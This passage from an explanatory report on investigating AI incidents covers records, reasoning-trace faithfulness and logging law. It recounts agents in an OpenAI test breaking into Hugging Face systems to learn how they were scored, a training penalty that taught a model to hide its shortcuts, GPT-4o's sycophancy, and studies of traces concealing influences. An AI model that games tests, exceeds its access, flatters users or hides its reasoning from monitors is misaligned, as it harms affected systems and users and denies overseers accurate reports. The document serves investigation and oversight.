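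A better record format would have reduced the reading. The agents had split files into fragments and labelled them in many different ways, so the investigators had to write search patterns to guess which fragments belonged together, and about 80,000 entries remained unclassified. The entries also didn't reliably show which run had written them, so an AI analyst had to search the transcripts to trace the 100 sampled messages. If the recorder had labelled every network request with the run, the action and the time, tracing the messages would have been a quick lookup with little room for error. Questions about deception would still have required reading, but the investigators would have had more time and money for it.

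### The questions OpenAI agreed to

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order did they happen?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents actively conceal what they were doing?
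6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how to correct it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans for improvement. The investigators could therefore establish much of what happened and some of the reasons for it, but they couldn't assess the changes meant to prevent a repeat.

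OpenAI is the main source on the role of training. It found that models had earned rewards during training for cheating and for breaking out of bounds, and that this behaviour had become more common in runs that contributed to the main model. OpenAI also reports that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is good evidence that unsolvable or very hard tasks helped set off the behaviour. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims.

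The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. There had been a near miss on 27 June, when a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation whose agents were already using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, agents overloaded the service that held the board, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement. The company had records of the warning signs, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised how much the message board mattered.

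The investigators also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents. It was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and after the attack OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it kept the investigators from running a replay, such as giving the model the same messages with a solvable task to see whether it would still join in. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so someone could still run that test in a properly isolated environment.

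### Criticism and precedent

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed that OpenAI's report mostly left the important open questions unanswered and showed little self-reflection, especially about the company's decisions and safety culture. He thought the investigators' report was much better, but the terms of their investigation excluded much of what he found missing from OpenAI's. Unlike the NTSB after the Tempe crash, they had no remit to examine the company's safety culture.

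OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general scope and terms. It allowed them to publish 30 verbatim extracts from reasoning traces, down from more than 100 in the private version, and they paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Their worry was realistic, because OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was prosecuting the company under US computer crime law.

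Even so, Wijk and colleagues believe that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps. Nine of its researchers spoke to them at some length. This is a strong argument for early access, and the jump in coverage between the second and third visits supports it. But all of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation, so it is a weaker precedent for investigating an unwilling company.

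### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Hugging Face's own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face needed more than its own logs to produce it. The agents had used a computer rented by another company's customer as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while fighting off the attack. It then matched these to the records of its own systems. The timeline's detail therefore depended partly on luck, since the computer might have held no logs or been out of reach.

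Investigators could infer something about the agents' aims from the action logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents sent a potentially destructive command to a cloud service, they asked it to simulate the result instead of carrying it out. This suggests they weren't trying to cause damage.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents attacked to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' reasoning traces that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but their traces often mention a scorer that would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI wasn't using such a check. An investigator with only the action logs might easily have missed this mistaken assumption, although the explanation is only as reliable as the traces.

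At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that they were each seeing part of the same incident. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it said it didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that its agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same online storage account during its investigation.

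That match is a good reason for organisations on both sides of an AI agent's actions to keep their own logs. OpenAI could explain what its agents were asked to do and how they reasoned, and Hugging Face could tell what happened to its systems. Each company's logs were also a check on the other's, like the bank's record in the wrong-payment example. Matching the logs would be quicker if agents identified themselves to the services they used, but agents that are breaking the rules may not do so, and investigators would still need shared times and account names.

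A third reconstruction came from people outside both companies. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, uses only material that the agents had left on public websites. Swarm traces decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence and said it already had the same material, but it hadn't known about the list of web links that contained the code. Those links had been publicly accessible for more than two months, and some led to access keys, which Hugging Face had cancelled in July.

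## Do an AI system's records show why it acted as it did?

The reasoning traces from the Hugging Face attack suggested a motive that the action logs alone did not show. But a trace may omit or misstate what caused an agent's behaviour, so investigators need to distinguish what the agent did, the reasons it gave, and what caused it to act.

In the wrong-payment example, the action was a transfer to the wrong account, the stated reason was the invoice's newer bank details, and the likely cause was the note that the scaffold had cut off. The stated reason was true but incomplete, and an investigator who relied on it would have blamed the model and left the scaffold unchanged.

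### Planting a hint

To test whether traces reflect what drives an answer, researchers plant an influence that they already know about:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, they take it that the hint caused the switch.
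4. They check whether the reasoning trace mentions relying on the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that suggestions from a supposed expert swayed models even though the models' reasoning never mentioned the suggestions. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two newer models that write long reasoning traces. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

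Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the hint's role appeared in the trace in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 result, but Young's hints were blunter, so this doesn't show that traces have become more reliable.

Young measured disclosure in two ways. One used an AI judge to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges.

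| Hint | Disclosed, according to the AI judge | Disclosed, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

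The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the word search counted any trace that mentioned the professor's view, even if the stated reasons for the answer were different. An investigator could make the same mistake by searching a trace for a suspicious email and assuming that any mention of it shows the email caused the system's action.

Young ran each question only once without a hint, so in some of the silent cases the model's answer may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. Counting those cases as failures of the trace would make the traces look somewhat worse than they are.

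The traces were still much more informative than the final answers. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. A recorder that saved only what the user saw would have lost most of these mentions.

Similar problems occur without artificial, planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of those answers is wrong, however sensible the reasoning behind it looks. In the paper's own experiments, some traces contained no false reason but left out an important part of the decision.

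A reasoning trace can contain an error that doesn't affect the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes maths problems in which a written step is wrong but the final answer is right. Following the written steps literally would have led to a different answer, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

Rationalisations in a trace are harder to catch than gaps. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to a source document when the task required it. In 65.1% of the traces from a Claude Sonnet model, the reasoning contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. Someone who read Claude's trace without the original instruction would see only what looked like responsible caution, which is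 another reason to save the full input.

Software can't yet reliably identify reasoning traces that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), detection based on automatic metrics fails when models are wrong, and investigators usually face those cases.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make a model's reasoning traces less informative. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning could teach it to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving.

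Google did this by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that included a penalty on reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related words, fell by 61% during training. But features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused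 the fall.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end. The number that its traces didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. Anyone who judged the model by the words in its traces would have reported a great improvement.

The change matters most to an investigator searching for similar cases. A search for traces that mention a shortcut would have missed about one in nine cases at the start of training and more than one in three by the end. No recorder can correct for this, because the model never wrote the missing words. Investigators should ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the text of the reasoning. If it did, they should treat the lack of a mention in the traces as weaker evidence.

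### Testing a cause by changing the input

Investigators can test an AI system's stated reason for an action if they can still replay the run many times, changing one input at a time and comparing how often the behaviour occurs.

Suppose an online shop's AI agent gives a customer a £900 refund that the shop's rules forbid. In its reasoning trace, the agent justifies the exception with the customer's photo of a damaged laptop. The customer had also claimed that a manager had approved the refund, which was untrue, and the trace doesn't mention this. The investigator runs three versions of the input 200 times each:

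| Input | Runs that ended in a refund | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Without the photo | 112 of 200 | 56% |
| Without the claim about the manager | 18 of 200 | 9% |

Some difference between the rates would arise by chance. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately:

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

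- **Removing the photo:** the rate fell by 4 percentage points, with a margin of about 10. The photo may have made no difference.
- **Removing the claim:** the rate fell by 51 points, with a margin of about 8. Chance is a very unlikely explanation.

The reason given in the trace had little measurable effect, but an input missing from the trace had a large effect. Writing stricter rules about photos would waste the shop's time. The shop should instead make the refund tool check its own records for a manager's approval.

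The agent still gave a refund in 9% of runs without the claim, so the investigator can't be certain that the claim caused the original refund. In another case, two inputs might each be enough to produce a refund. Removing either one alone would then change very little, so the investigator should also try removing both. Someone who tests twenty irrelevant changes at this level of confidence should expect about one to look important by chance, so a surprising result needs a second set of runs.

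An investigator can alter the trace as well as the input. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied from task to task. If an agent makes the same decision without a step, that step probably didn't matter much, however prominent it is in the text.

The later part of a reasoning trace is especially doubtful as evidence of how a model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the text. The two often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled on an answer. The models were fairly small, and the estimate of when each one had settled was indirect, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

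### GPT-4o and a cause outside the log

Rerunning a system with altered inputs can identify which input set off a behaviour, but it can't show why the model responds to that input as it does. The cause may be the model's training, as it was when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

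The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A complete log of a conversation with the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o would contain the user's message, the system prompt and the flattering reply, but nothing about the thumbs-up clicks that helped shape the model weeks or months earlier. A single reply might not look like a failure, because the problem was a pattern across the conversations of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put their number at 500 million a week.

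One outsider looked for the cause in the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. The comparison was reasonable, but OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency fix, so a difference between the two versions could have been part of that fix rather than the cause.

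Running the same conversations on the old and new models would have been more informative. If only the new model flattered people, the update caused the flattery. Finding out which change in the update caused it would take more training. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but to test every combination of three changes, it would have to train 2³ = 8 versions of the model, and for ten changes, 1,024.

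An investigator of a failure like this would need records that no conversation log contains:

- every change in the update, and the dates when each version reached users
- the reward signals used in training, how much weight each had, and what the weights were before
- the training data, including the users' feedback
- saved copies of the model from before and after each stage of training
- the results of tests before release, any objections from testers, and the reasons for going ahead

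Copies of a model saved during training can help investigators narrow their search to one training stage. *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's safety team, attributes Gemini's safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers.

The record of the decision to release matters just as much for preventing a repeat. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for flattery. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so the company went ahead. This was an organisational cause, like Uber's failure to check on its operators. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The company hadn't announced the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little information about the changes, so an outside investigator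 would have had trouble knowing which records to ask for.

### Why traces are still worth keeping

Reasoning traces can still be useful. Baker and colleagues had one AI model monitor another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for shortcuts in programming tasks. They found that the monitor could be far more effective when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitoring traces will miss some misbehaviour, but recommend it alongside other methods.

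Investigators can assess the trace better than a monitor can because they have more time and can compare it with the tool logs. If the shop's agent wrote that it had checked the refund policy, investigators can check the log to see whether it opened the file. If it wrote out a plan to avoid a check and its next tool call did that, the two records support each other. An openly stated plan to cheat is usually better evidence than a respectable justification, which models get plenty of practice at producing in training, and the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence than either.

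Even a misleading trace can suggest something to test. In the refund example, the trace led the investigator to try removing the photo, and the result ruled out the obvious explanation.

Future traces may contain less of a system's reasoning, however. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote an appeal for developers to report such changes.

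## What records does the law require today?

Investigators in Williston could use a memory card because Tesla had chosen to fit one. The EU and China now require a recorder in new passenger cars, but legal duties for AI software are only beginning. The EU's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" AI systems from December 2027. Most current rules for the most capable general models concern reporting serious incidents. Ordinary AI agents usually fall under none of these rules.

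### Which AI systems will need logs

The AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first consists of systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The second consists of AI systems that are safety components of products, such as medical devices and lifts, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

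The logging duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Legislators said that technical standards and national preparations were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

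The duties will never apply to many older systems. If a company starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027, the logging rules won't apply to that tool unless the company later significantly changes its design. A rival that launches the same kind of tool a month later will have to comply from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this exemption, but their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

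The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component, even inside a regulated product.

Logging rules for robots will mostly come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must add equivalent rules to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 12 of the AI Act, on logging, and Article 19, on how long providers keep logs. The Omnibus doesn't require them to reflect Article 26, which covers the companies that use the systems. A factory that runs a robot may therefore have no matching duty to keep the robot's logs.

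The Machinery Regulation already contains something close to an ethical black box. From January 2027, it requires some machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. A robot like Rose's would probably have to record a decision to stop before hitting her, but not why it was wandering around the flat. The regulation also allows these data to be used only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules. Investigators looking for the cause of an accident would need another legal basis to obtain them.

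### What Article 12 requires

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
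- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The three purposes don't include finding the cause of an accident, although logs kept for them would often help. A provider could satisfy all three by regularly recording error rates and keeping a record of software changes. An investigator would usually also need the inputs and outputs from the run that went wrong.

Article 12 requires a system to be able to generate logs, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep those logs. None of the three explicitly requires logging to stay switched on, though a provider can require this in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

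Only one kind of system has a specific list of fields. Remote biometric identification picks people out by their faces or other physical features, usually at a distance and without their taking part, for instance when police compare passers-by with a watchlist. Its logs must include at least:

- the date and time when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
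- the identity of the people who verified the result

If the police stop the wrong person, an investigator can use this list to find the image, the watchlist and the officers who confirmed the match. The Langfuse log at the company in *Engaged AI Governance* couldn't provide such names. But the list doesn't include what the officers saw on their screens or the system's confidence score. Like Tom, who approved the wrong payment, the officers may have had too little information to catch the mistake.

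The list is even less useful when the system misses someone. It covers input data only "for which the search has led to a match", so the log need not include the image of a wanted person who walked past unrecognised. Privacy is a good reason for this limit, because keeping every non-match would mean keeping the faces of everyone who passed the camera. But the limit will make misses much harder to investigate than false alarms.

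Article 12 does not specify which fields any other high-risk system must record. The appliedAI Institute recommends choosing fields based on the system's risk assessment and intended purpose. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers both insulin pumps and exam marking, but a provider who overlooks a risk will probably also fail to log the events that would reveal it.

Article 12 doesn't set a format for logs or require them to be tamper-evident. A guide for companies from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends that each record include a unique identifier, the identity of the user or system that logged the event, and the context in which the record arose. It also recommends that records be accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes. The guide isn't legally binding, so a company could use an ordinary editable file and argue that it had complied with Article 12.

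### Six months, if the logs are under your control

Under Article 19, a provider must keep the logs of its high-risk system for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires.

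Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. Suppose an employer uses a recruitment tool that runs on the provider's servers, and the provider built the tool on another company's AI model. The provider must keep the tool's logs, and the employer must keep any logs it holds. The company behind the model isn't the provider of the recruitment tool, so Article 19 doesn't require that company to keep its own record of the same requests. Investigators might then be unable to find out the serving conditions they need for an exact replay.

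Keeping logs for six months is enough to investigate a mistake that people notice quickly, such as the payment to Harlow Printing, which came to light in two weeks. Discrimination in recruitment can take much longer to discover, because a rejected applicant may suspect nothing until a researcher publishes statistics a year later. An employer that kept its logs for exactly six months would no longer have them by then. It would have broken Article 26(6) only if six months was too short for the tool's purpose, which is hard to judge in advance.

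### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out, a *serious incident* is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
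- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses don't count. Even for actual harm, companies will have to interpret terms that the Act leaves vague or undefined. DLA Piper reports that this lack of clarity has drawn broad criticism from industry.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, on a website that reproduces the Act, gives the final deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

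| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which helps when the cause takes more than 15 days to find. AECL spent far longer than that on the Therac-25 without finding the fault. Medical devices have their own reporting system, so under Article 73 their makers report only breaches of fundamental rights.

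After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities, but Article 73 doesn't establish an independent investigator like the NTSB, so the provider leads the investigation of its own system.

One sentence in Article 73 protects the evidence by barring the provider, before it tells the authorities, from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 treats corrective action as part of the investigation, so the ban seems to cover emergency fixes, such as OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt. But once the provider has told the authorities, it can alter the system, and Article 73 doesn't expressly require it to save a copy of the original, so an authority that wanted to run a replay would have to act fast.

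The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 73's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems will probably have little effect until December 2027, because no rule in force before then makes a system high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025, although the Act had called for finished guidance by August of that year.

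### Unfinished standards

Companies will look to technical standards for the detail missing from Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), by a specialist in AI standards, describes how two of them fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers the technical side of logging, and the European standard EN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

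VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which describes three occasions for logging: routine operation, automated checks, and human interventions. The log must contain error codes, their severity, any retries or fallback measures, timestamps, and the components involved. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, but an annex gives a sample data structure.

This emphasis on errors suits conventional software better than AI agents. When Priya's agent paid the wrong account, no component produced an error code, because each had worked as its programmers intended. A log could contain every item in VDE's summary and still omit the note the scaffold had cut off.

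The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event more broadly, to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a safety check that should have run but didn't could belong in the log. The draft also ties the retention period to the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep logs until people can identify and attribute it. For a recruitment tool, that could mean much longer than six months.

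CEN's draft sets a lower standard for what investigators should be able to reconstruct. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A system can pass this test of conformity and still cause harm. If the Harlow agent had been high-risk, its log might have shown version 3.2 working exactly as sold, because shortening the supplier's entry was part of how that version worked.

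CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin. Companies won't have to follow it, but doing so could give them a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities start by assuming they have met the legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must review a standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal before this presumption applies. If that takes more than six months, providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems will have to design their logs without this protection.

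### Recorders in road vehicles

The law on vehicle recorders is older and more specific, but it varies widely between countries.

| Place | Event data recorder in ordinary cars | Recorder for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Optional; federal rules apply if the car has one | No federal requirement |
| European Union | Compulsory in all new cars since July 2024 | Compulsory |
| Germany | EU rule | Also compulsory under national law, with its own list of data |
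| China | Compulsory in new passenger cars since January 2022 | Compulsory under a standard in effect since January 2026 |
| Great Britain | Did not adopt the EU requirement when it took effect | Framework law passed in 2024; detailed rules still to come |

Part 563 applies to a vehicle only "if equipped" with an EDR, so a manufacturer can avoid the rule by leaving the EDR out. Few manufacturers do this. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, cites an estimate that more than 99% of new vehicles have an EDR.

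Being optional still weakens the rule, as the dispute over the 20-second recording showed. The 2024 rule required the longer recording from September 2027. Carmakers objected that they would have to redesign some models halfway through their production run, and warned that they might switch off EDRs where a redesign wasn't feasible. In May 2026, NHTSA gave them more time, partly because it accepted that the original deadline could leave some cars with no recorder at all. The new schedule for most manufacturers is:

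| Cars built from | Share of EDR-equipped cars that must record 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| September 2028 | 25% |
| September 2029 | 50% |
| September 2030 | 75% |
| September 2031 | 100% |

Small manufacturers have until September 2032. The percentages apply only to cars with an EDR. A company that builds a million such cars in the first year must equip 250,000 of them to make the longer recording. If it removed the EDR from 200,000 of the million, that requirement would fall to 200,000.

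The campaign group opposed the delay, arguing that the upgrade needed only minor software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, which makes the carmakers' warning look exaggerated. The carmakers' better argument was about timing, because a larger capacitor can mean a new circuit board and housing, and possibly new crash tests. But NHTSA was in a weak position to test that argument, because any manufacturer that disliked its conclusion could legally drop the recorder.

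The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 made event data recorders compulsory in new types of car from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. Drivers can't switch them off. The requirement has applied to new types of bus and lorry since January 2026 and will apply to all new buses and lorries from January 2029. The regulation also requires automated vehicles to have a recorder designed for them.

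Germany has required more since 2017. Its Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly automated driving to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a technical fault. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act instead requires records from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Both limits are reasonable, because German legislators wanted to stop cars building up a long history of people's journeys, while the AI Act's minimum is meant to stop evidence disappearing too soon.

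In 2021 Germany required driverless vehicles to record a longer list of data, including speed, acceleration, weather conditions, software status and commands sent from outside. The vehicle must store these data in accidents and near misses, and when it swerves or changes lanes unexpectedly. The UN negotiators postponed the question of near misses, but German legislators required these records without first settling every technical detail, so manufacturers have to decide what counts as a near miss.

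China's mandatory standard for automated driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers set requirements for collecting and sharing data, and the government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides for inspectors who carry out safety investigations, as in aviation. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on advanced AI provides for equivalent inspectors.

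The UN rules adopted in June 2026 could make countries' treatment of automated vehicles more alike. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It makes a DSSAD a condition of approval in countries that apply it. The United States doesn't use this approval system. It takes part in the parallel global technical regulation, but a vote in favour would only oblige NHTSA to begin considering domestic rules. Sidley expects that the US "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text into its own regulations. In 2026, NHTSA also rejected a request to add a DSSAD standard to its EDR rule, saying it was outside the proposal's scope.

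### The most capable general models

Separate rules in the AI Act cover general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Article 55 requires their providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Providers must therefore keep records about an incident after it comes to light, but this duty does not require them to log a model's daily activity in case one occurs.

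The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for these providers to show compliance. Its signatories agree to report the chain of events behind an incident and the model's part in it, and to keep the documentation for at least five years. Describing the chain of events would be hard without some kind of log, so the code gives signatories a reason to have one. It doesn't specify which inputs, tool calls or reasoning traces the log should contain.

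California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar. Developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description in plain language. The law's one retention rule requires developers that black out parts of their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. It would not have required OpenAI to keep the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

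New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version of the bill would also have required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Those records would have been useful for checking a company's claims about a model before release, but they wouldn't have covered what agents do in use.

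The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to keep logs. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could include logging, and auditors would have good reason to ask for it, since they can't check how a company handled an incident it kept no record of.

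### Ordinary AI agents

Priya's agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers. Its maker also doesn't become subject to California's incident rules just by building on someone else's frontier model. Accounting and banking laws require records of the payment, but not of how the agent came to make it.

EU rules for an agent depend more on its job than on how much freedom it has. If Priya's company used the same model and scaffold to rank job applicants, the system would generally be high-risk and would need logs from December 2027. An agent that can delete a company's files or spend its money without anyone's approval may not need any logs. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes describing which technologies an assessment body is qualified to check.

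None of these AI laws requires the maker of an ordinary agent to record the full input to the model, the tool calls and their replies, or what a human approver saw. Even for high-risk systems, none requires the model's provider to keep a retired version so that investigators can run it again.

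## How can a duty to keep records be separated from a duty to explain decisions to users?

The AI Act's logging rules help people who monitor or inspect a system. They do little for someone who has failed an automated credit check and wants to know why. That person needs an *explanation*, which is an account of the decision for the people who used the system or were affected by it.

Either duty can exist without the other. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, note that nobody can make an American jury explain why it believed a witness. The court still keeps a transcript, which an appeal court can use to check how the judge ran the trial. A shop assistant who refuses a refund usually gives a reason but keeps no record.

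| | Duty to keep records | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|
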